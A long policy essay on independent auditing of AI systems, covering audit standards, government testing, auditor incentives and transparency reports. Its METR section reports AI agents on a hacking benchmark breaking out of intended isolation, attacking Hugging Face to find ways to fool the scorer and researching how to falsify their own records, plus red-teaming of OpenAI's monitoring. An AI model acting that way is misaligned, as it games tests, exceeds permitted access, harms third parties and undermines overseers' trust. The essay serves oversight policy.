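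The audits were weakest on the questions that matter most to the public. Auditors can confirm that a platform has written a risk assessment more easily than they can find out whether its recommendations harm teenagers. The law requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, but auditors had no agreed test of effectiveness and often used definitions and benchmarks that came from the platforms. Some also reached no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was investigating.

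Terzis, Veale and Gaumann anticipated some of this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, published before the first reports. They warned that the standardised methods and tight timetables of traditional audit firms could crowd out more ambitious ways of examining algorithms. Illinois runs the same risk if developers hire large accounting firms that treat the audit as a review of paperwork. Even so, the EU's audits have given the public an outsider's list of a company's failures, with a dated response to each, which voluntary transparency reports rarely contain.

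### Can audits begin before there is a standard?

One objection to compulsory audits is that there is no agreed way to do them. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these were not written for judging whether a model could help someone make a virus. The Frontier Model Forum said in August 2025 that prescribed standards for third-party assessment did not yet exist. Anthropic said in September 2026 that there were still none for the access and reporting of embedded evaluators. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Without common criteria, two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same company, and developers could look for the more lenient auditor.

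Supporters can reply that standards grow from practice. Certifiers were already issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO published specific rules for their auditors. Frontier evaluators have begun to write standards too. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Nobody could have written detailed rules for embedded evaluators before some had tried the work. METR's pilot improved on earlier contracts that had required it to submit certain reports for the company's approval, and METR used the experience to call for clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

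Brundage and colleagues expect early auditing practices to shape later law and propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to keep those practices sound. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The US has a similar body for the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits need meaningful safety standards to measure companies against.

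The reply is convincing about methods. Auditors can learn by experience which records to request, how to repeat a dangerous test securely and how to report what they could not see. They cannot learn from experience how much risk the public should accept, and an auditor who decided that privately would be making policy. If the first auditors in Illinois look only at documents, they could also set a poor example that later auditors cite as accepted practice. The legislature could make this less likely by specifying, before 2028, that auditors may test the models and must say publicly when redactions hide evidence that matters to their conclusions.

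## The case for government testing, and the case for waiting

Some critics think governments, rather than private auditors, should decide how much risk the public accepts and should test the most capable models themselves. Others, mostly business associations, think lawmakers should wait because nobody can yet write criteria worth enforcing.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but it does not define acceptable. When the Act was still a proposal, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would therefore do much of the real rule-making.

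Most companies will probably follow a harmonised standard to gain the presumption of conformity, so whatever the standard requires becomes the rule in practice. Committees in private associations write these standards. Taking part requires time and expertise, which large companies can provide more easily than trade unions or civil rights groups can. The European Parliament cannot veto the finished standards.

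A future standard might require hiring software to shortlist women at no less than 70% of the men's rate. The CV-ranking software, which shortlists women at 75% of the men's rate, would pass, but it would fail if the limit were 80%. A statistician can measure the ratio, but no measurement shows which limit is fair to the women who apply.

Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2025) argues more broadly that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to AI providers themselves, without adequate oversight or redress. Smuha and Yeung also doubt that methods from product safety can protect fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on the pressure at which a boiler becomes dangerous, but legislatures and courts usually decide how much unequal treatment an employer must justify, and people who dislike the answer can vote or appeal.

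Defenders of the system reply that public authorities never gave up control. The Commission requests the standards and can refuse to cite one that falls short, or write common specifications instead. The Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard, though the Commission decides how to respond. Regulators can also act against a dangerous system already on sale, even if it complies with the Act.

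A regulator's power to intervene is a good answer to the objection that private bodies make the final decision, but it does less to address their initial control over the limits, because the regulator intervenes only after the software has ranked real applicants. The regulator must then show why a limit that a committee of experts agreed on is wrong, and it needs staff who can do that for many products at once. If legislators set the most contested limits themselves, standards bodies could concentrate on how to measure compliance.

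### What public testers can do now

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. If the documents it demands are not enough to establish whether a developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can itself evaluate the model and require access to it, including to its source code. Article 93 lets the Office require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

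However, the AI Office does not approve models before release, and it may appoint outside experts to carry out its evaluations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the Office held about how qualified and independent these experts should be. So even the most powerful public tester may rely on private assessors, although it chooses them and they work for it.

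Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models, but the government set it up in 2023 without legal powers over developers, so it tests the models that companies agree to share. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, works the same way. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

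CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary. A new government could change the terms again, and a company could presumably decline to renew.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 leaves testing voluntary. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set this period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, also calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

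| Body or measure | What it provides | Can a developer refuse? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demands for documents, evaluation of general-purpose models | Only at the risk of a fine | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Inspection of high-risk systems on sale | No | Yes, by ordering its withdrawal or recall |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of models that developers share | Yes | No |
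| US CAISI | Tests under agreements with developers | Yes | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Early access for government and some infrastructure operators | Yes | No |

The need for secrecy is sometimes a good reason for the government to do the testing, because an agency can use classified knowledge of cyberattacks that no private auditor should hold. But secret criteria weaken the democratic case for government testing. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), advocates asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind the order. Until the administration publishes it, voters know less about what its testers consider dangerous than they can learn from a published standard.

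### What would make outside assessment useful

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The warning covers every kind of outside assessor, including a government body that approves models before release.

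A useful system would have to avoid all three failures. Assessors would need to look where the danger arises. For a frontier model, that may be inside the company, and for hiring software, it may be in how the employer uses the rankings. Assessors would need to cover ordinary harms, such as wrongly rejected job applications, as well as catastrophes. The system should also leave harmed people at least as able to challenge a company as they were before.

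New York City requires audits of some hiring software, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer can conclude that it needs no audit because its recruiters make the real decisions.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given a developer a rebuttable presumption against liability if a private body had certified its AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). This could have protected companies at the public's expense, because someone injured by a certified system would have started the court case at a disadvantage, even if the certifier's work had been superficial.

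A well-designed law would still need tests that work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It adds that there is little agreement about which risks matter most, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. A government laboratory faces the same problems, because its advantages in access and authority don't make a poor test more accurate.

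### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

In 2024 Anthropic argued that developers, governments and academics should work out a testing regime by trial and error, because it was not obvious what standards would be appropriate. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory tests and the power to block or reverse a release. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes both positions.

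Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

The commentator Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, summarises how testing would lead to enforcement. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could then block a release or even a training run inside the company, but it would have to follow a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. A qualified agency would hold back models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power because it rewards developers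 for making models safer. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train.

This would fill the main gap in the Illinois audit law, under which a developer chooses the danger threshold and the auditor checks only whether the developer kept to it. If an agency set and published its own thresholds, that choice would be public. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. Amodei says that compliance should not shield companies from liability, which would avoid the problem with the early version of SB 813.

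Anthropic's conduct is an argument for making the rules compulsory. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competitive and investor pressure. If a company that supports the longer wait will not adopt it alone, its rivals are unlikely to do so.

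David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

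The point about custom models is weak if the rules cover only frontier models. Amodei's June proposal applied to models above a threshold of computing power, and a model that sorts a company's invoices would not reach it. Sacks has a better point about new competitors. Anthropic could afford to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and did, but a start-up that had borrowed heavily for one large training run might go bankrupt if an agency blocked it.

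Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Regulating small models would cover the dangerous ones, but it would also make Sacks's objection about costs much stronger. Lawmakers would have to choose between exempting some dangerous models and imposing costs on many harmless ones.

Anthropic might well benefit from rules that slow its rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a similar point about Amodei's September essay, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should police itself. The November plan, however, would give government the decisive power, including over Anthropic's own training runs. Regulatory capture therefore does not fully explain the plan, but legislators should still get advice on the thresholds from people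 who do not work for the companies that would be bound by them.

### Are audit mandates premature?

The California Chamber of Commerce argued for waiting in July 2025, when it testified against AB 1405, the state's bill to register AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), the Chamber's witness called the bill "premature" because the field had neither objective standards nor a professional framework for judging auditors. The witness argued that a registry without them would encourage audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told legislators that the field also lacked the resources to carry out audits. It preferred impact assessments, which companies can do themselves.

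The CV-ranking software shows why missing standards are a serious problem. One auditor counts everyone who applied and reports the 75% ratio. Another counts only applicants who met the job's minimum requirements, say 400 men and 250 women, including everyone on the shortlist (200 men and 120 women). The shortlisting rates are then 50% for men and 48% for women, and the ratio is 96%. Both calculations are correct, but the vendor would prefer to hire the auditor who reports 96%.

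Supporters of outside assessment have noticed the same weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not define who qualifies as an outside assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does allow signatories to differ in this way.

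Supporters of AB 1405 answered that the bill did not require anyone to have an audit. It set rules for auditors in case other laws required audits, so the business coalition was wrong to describe it as a mandatory auditing regime. Supporters also argued that a young profession needs structure to grow. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, said a public list of auditors and their qualifications would help businesses that had never hired one.

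Waiting also harms people. TechEquity Action, another supporter, pointed to automated systems with error rates above 90% that had affected people's access to unemployment benefits and health insurance. An auditor would hardly need an agreed standard to notice errors that frequent. The lack of a standard is a better reason to delay verdicts on close cases, such as the 75% and 96% ratios, than to delay audits altogether. A 2024 report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggests that, in the meantime, auditors should use consensus standards where they exist and otherwise publish their methods so that others can judge them.

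The objection would be more persuasive if its supporters said what would end the wait. A version of SB 813 that California's Assembly considered in July 2026 would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits and review them every year. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that technology trade associations opposed that bill too. They may have had good objections to its details, but a legislature cannot wait indefinitely for standards while the same industry opposes creating the body that would write them.

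### The cost to the state and to small firms

California's Government Operations Agency expected AB 1405 to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year for a website, staff and complaint handling, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The bill let the agency charge auditors fees to cover reasonable administrative costs. If 100 auditors enrolled and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a specialist firm with five employees might not, and the state would then have fewer auditors who understand AI.

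The California Board of Accountancy expected the July 2025 version of the bill to produce inconsistent audits at very different prices, and warned that several regulators might end up overseeing the same people. The law that Governor Newsom approved in 2026 opens the registry two years later than that version would have, which gives the agency more time to deal with these problems.

A fixed audit cost burdens the smallest companies most. A large frontier developer could easily afford the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, but a developer with $2 million in annual revenue would spend 15% to 30% of it on the audit. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois spares small developers this expense. A law that applied to all hiring software would need cheaper audits or some public support, perhaps through the funding clearinghouse proposed in the Federation of American Scientists'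 *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argue that compulsory assessment of the largest models would help small firms. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a big developer's model has to accept the developer's terms. If the developer must pay for an independent assessment, the start-up receives information that it could neither demand nor afford to produce. Small model developers would also benefit, because steady demand would bring more assessors into the market and lower the price of assessments. The argument is plausible for firms that buy access to models, provided they can understand the results. The prediction of lower prices is more speculative, since a mandate could also raise them while qualified assessors remain scarce.

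To deal with that shortage, Soder and Oueslati proposed that the EU's Code of Practice require outside assessment by default and exempt a developer only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final code has a similar exception for signatories whose early search for an evaluator fails.

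## Whether assessors paid by the company can be independent

Developers usually pay their own assessors. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers and the EU's notified bodies charge the companies they assess, and Illinois's auditors will do the same from 2028. Assessors also often need the company's cooperation to see its models and records, and they hope it will hire them again.

Defenders of this arrangement reply that companies pay their financial auditors too, and that an assessor known for leniency would soon lose business because nobody would believe its reports. This argument is most convincing when a company wants to win over a sceptical buyer. When a law requires a report, the company and its rivals may all prefer a lenient assessor. ISO/IEC 42006 bans consulting for certification clients, but this doesn't remove the assessor's incentive to be lenient, because the client still pays the certification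 fee.

### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an auditor charges a frontier developer $1 million a year, keeps $200,000 of it as profit, and expects to retain the client for another five years. If an honest adverse report would make the developer switch auditors, it would cost the auditor $1 million in future profit. A false favourable report would keep the client, but suppose there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, and that fines, lawsuits and lost business would then cost the auditor $8 million. The expected penalty is $400,000, so the auditor is $600,000 better off on average with the false report.

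The figures are invented, but the conclusion still holds if some of them change. If the developer were only 50% likely to leave after an adverse report, an honest report would still cost the assessor $500,000 on average, more than the expected penalty for a false one. With the original figures, a false report is no longer profitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 12.5%. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients might also lose far more than $8 million in a scandal. A specialist in frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would do it more harm.

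### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from Indian factories, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the terms on which real auditors worked and measured the effects (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. In the part of the system the experiment covered, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured water and air pollutants, and sent a report to the state's pollution board. The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to decertify auditors that filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly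 $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits at 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Of these, 233 were randomly chosen to follow new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. Each plant under the new rules had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. A central fund raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an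 auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers ran the same backchecks at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the board's attention. Under the new rules, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%.

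Pollution also fell at plants under the new rules. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their average pollution had dropped by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants risked the board's harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, which it reserved for readings far above the limit.

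The large improvement in Gujarat seems to have come from changing the auditors' terms of work rather than from hiring more honest people. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully where the plant neither chose nor paid them. Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial however hard they try.

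Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they could not measure each part's effect, though they found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They expected the parts to depend on each other. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. With backchecks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win clients, and a randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip the work. The reforms also did not stop plants from avoiding the audit altogether. About 30% of plants under either set of rules submitted no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the requirement applied to them.

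### How far the result applies to AI

In the hypothetical calculation, backchecks on 20% of audits would raise the expected penalty to at least $1.6 million if they exposed every false report they covered. That is more than the $1 million the auditor stands to lose by being honest. The Gujarat backchecks could expose nearly all the false reports they covered because pollution has an agreed measure. Two engineers can sample the same chimney in the same way and compare the result with a legal limit.

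Some AI assessments could work like this. A second auditor could recalculate the shortlisting rates of the CV-ranking software from the same records, and the law could specify whether to count every applicant or only those who met the job's minimum requirements. An assessor can also store the exact version of a model and test it again, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

But assessors must use judgement to decide whether a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate. If a second assessor disagreed with the first, the first could reply that experts often disagree. If backchecks exposed only a quarter of the false reports they covered, the total chance of discovery would be about 10% and the expected penalty about $800,000, so the false report would be profitable again.

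Random assignment is also harder for AI. In the first year, 42 audit firms were working in the Gujarat sample, and most could do the same job at any plant. Far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise, so a lottery might assign a biosecurity group to assess whether a developer's computers are secure against theft. The lesson from Gujarat that applies best to AI is that rotating auditors and threatening to revoke their licences were not enough while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

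### Why untrustworthy websites bought a privacy seal

Gujarat's plants had to be audited, but many AI certificates are voluntary, so the companies that apply may differ from those that don't. Edelman (2009) studied this problem in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, using the example of TRUSTe, a US organisation that sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year.

Adverse selection occurs when the people most eager to enter a deal are those the other side least wants. A website that sends its visitors junk mail has a lot to gain from a seal that makes it look respectable. Such a site will fail a careful check or not bother to apply, but if the certifier relies mainly on what applicants declare, the site gets the seal by paying the fee. Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that a seal should raise a buyer's trust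 only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up at websites with fresh email addresses and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware. The sample contained about half a million of the web's most popular sites.

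| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 94.6% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 97.5% |

About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so the seal should have made visitors trust a site slightly less. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

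The ratings measured something slightly different from what TRUSTe certified. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, although visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. These figures suggest that TRUSTe did some screening, but not that it rejected the right applicants. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a member to change anything.

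In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman blamed the way certifiers earn money, since they collect a fee only when they issue a certificate. But payment can't be the whole explanation. BBBOnLine, a rival that also charged the sites it certified, evaluated applicants in detail, and 284 of its 287 members in the sample were trustworthy, though the difference from uncertified sites was too small to support a firm conclusion. Its detailed evaluations slowed certification. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new ones.

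ISO/IEC 42001 certification takes much more work than TRUSTe's seal did, which should deter some bad applicants. The greater risk is that certifiers compete for clients by asking fewer questions. Someone could check by repeating Edelman's comparison, for example running the same bias test on hiring software from certified and uncertified vendors. Making audits compulsory would prevent adverse selection, because every company would need one, careful or not, but companies could still look for a lenient auditor.

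### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that took part in the embedded assessments at Anthropic, accepts no fees from AI companies. Its inquiry into a hacking incident in July 2026 is a good test of how independent this makes it.

OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that included many tasks nobody could complete as instructed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for clues about how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour.

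METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, and spent an estimated $400,000 of them. METR needed AI for the analysis because it had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of this work, was also one of the two models behind the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had sometimes misled the investigators.

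METR could probably have bought the credits, since $400,000 was less than 1% of the around $71 million in commitments that, according to its *Updates*, it had raised in the six months to August. But it depended on OpenAI for things it could not have bought: unredacted transcripts, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and a version of the model without the cybersecurity filters that had at first obstructed its work.

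OpenAI also had considerable influence over the scope. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested, and OpenAI chose the dates. The inquiry did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general account of the scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

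METR had some safeguards of its own. The report states at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and discloses any conflicts of interest that it can't remove. It admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions for this report, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

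Commenters on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the online forum LessWrong disagreed about this. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse METR access next time. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the first data proved incomplete, and that the result was much better than a report from OpenAI alone.

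The report includes findings that OpenAI probably did not like publishing, such as agents researching how to falsify their own records. The report did not end the relationship. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. METR can evidently criticise OpenAI and keep its access, at least within an agreed scope. Outsiders cannot know whether it would have kept that access if it had insisted on the excluded questions.

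An assessor can be blunter if it has other ways to do its work. Buck, who works at Redwood, has said that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the organisation's existence. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify in inquiries like this one. As far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Such a power would address the dependence on company consent, which rules about fees cannot do.

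### What each remedy would change

The remedies below act on different parts of the assessor's calculation, so a law could combine several of them.

| Remedy | Incentive it weakens | Incentive it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on result-dependent pay | A bonus for a favourable report | The hope of repeat work | Very little |
| Ban on financial interests | Profit from the client's success | Future audit fees | Fewer eligible assessors |
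| Cooling-off period | The hope of a job with the client | Future audit fees | Harder recruitment |
| Rotation | Future fees from the same client | The value of a lenient reputation | Each new assessor has to learn the company |
| Pooled funding | The client's control over payment | The client's choice of assessor | A levy or donors, and someone to set prices |
| Clearinghouse that assigns assessors | The client's control over both payment and choice | Dependence on access, unless the law guarantees it | A new institution and some poor matches |

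California's SB 813 and Illinois's audit law both ban pay that depends on an assessor's findings. Under the final text in GovBuddy, an independent verification organization (IVO) may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on what it finds. The ban has almost no downside and prevents the crudest deals, in which a company pays for a favorable result. But an auditor could still charge $1 million whatever it finds and worry about being rehired next year. Free model credits might also be allowed under the payment rule. A company's power to redact the report could raise harder questions when the California agency considers whether an IVO is free from that company's control.

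Illinois also prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would profit if a clean report raised their price, so the rule removes a conflict of interest. It could also exclude some of the few organisations with relevant expertise, especially if regulators read "financial interest" to include other business between the two. Nor does independence make an auditor qualified. While the bill was in committee, WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports, a state senator objected that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The legislature then tightened the rules on who may conduct audits.

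Illinois did less to raise an auditor's risk of being found out, since even state officials may see only a redacted audit report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers must keep the full version for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards, so an investigator might eventually obtain it through a court. But an auditor has less reason to fear a check that may come years later than one that may come next week, as it could in Gujarat.

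A cooling-off period would stop an assessor's staff from taking a job with a client for perhaps a year or two after an assessment. Without one, an evaluator who hopes to work at a developer has a personal reason to go easy on it, even if the evaluator's employer is a charity. But the same people have the skills for both jobs. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* explains that METR already has to compete with frontier developers for staff, and a long ban on moving to a developer would make METR's jobs less attractive.

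Rotation reduces the profit an auditor can lose by being honest. With a three-year limit, an auditor that has just finished its first year can lose at most two more years of profit, or $400,000. That only equals the expected penalty for a false report, and by the third year the auditor has no future profit from that client to lose. Gujarat had this limit, but auditors still misreported because a reputation for leniency could win them the next client. For frontier AI, rotation might also force a company to replace its auditor just when the auditor had begun to understand it, because the high-assurance audits that Brundage and colleagues propose last several years.

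Pooled funding pays assessors from a common source, either a levy on companies or donations. Donations have allowed METR to refuse fees, but donors can lose interest or have strong views about AI. A levy would be steadier, but someone would have to set the price of an assessment, and a price below the cost of doing it properly would encourage the corner-cutting seen in Gujarat. If companies still chose their assessors, the assessors would still have a reason to please them.

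The clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose at the Federation of American Scientists would change who chooses the auditor as well as who pays. It would be a new federal body that accredits AI auditors against minimum standards, pays them from an industry fee and assigns them to companies as a neutral intermediary. Of all these remedies, it comes closest to the Gujarat reforms. If ten developers each had an audit costing $1 million, the fees would have to raise $10 million a year. If the clearinghouse also adopted backchecks, repeating one audit in five would add at most $2 million. The clearinghouse's own staff would cost extra, but the total would still be small for companies with yearly revenues above $500 million.

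Funding is a smaller obstacle than political pressure and voluntary participation. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and a clearinghouse under government oversight could come under the same pressure when it assigned an auditor to a company that the president liked or disliked. The industry fee would also be optional, so a developer with something to hide could stay out and hire its own assessor unless Congress made membership compulsory for the largest developers.

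## Whether transparency reports let outsiders check compliance

A transparency report needs no assessor, which avoids the problem of who pays one but leaves readers to check compliance themselves. They can do so only if companies publish on time, leave out nothing important and make claims that outsiders can test. Someone with the power to act must also read the reports, or companies will face few consequences for breaking their promises.

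### Do companies publish on time?

Google and OpenAI have each explained a missing report with a label they defined themselves. In March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card and published one about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

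Other developers had similar gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the flagship models of 13 developers and found that only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had assessed their model's risks before release and published the results at launch. Model cards have since become common. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns them into trading cards so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting, covers 28 models from nine developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This is good evidence that developers write model cards, but not that they published every card on launch day.

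California's SB 53 leaves less room for such labels, because it defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. But outsiders rarely know that amount. Among the 13 developers, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing their final training run had used. If a developer released a model without a report today, outsiders might have to estimate the amount to tell whether the law required one.

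### How complete are the reports?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of what developers disclose. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses.) Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the index three times since 2023. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes as "concrete, specific, and decidable". One of the original indicators was whether the developer disclosed the size of its model. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

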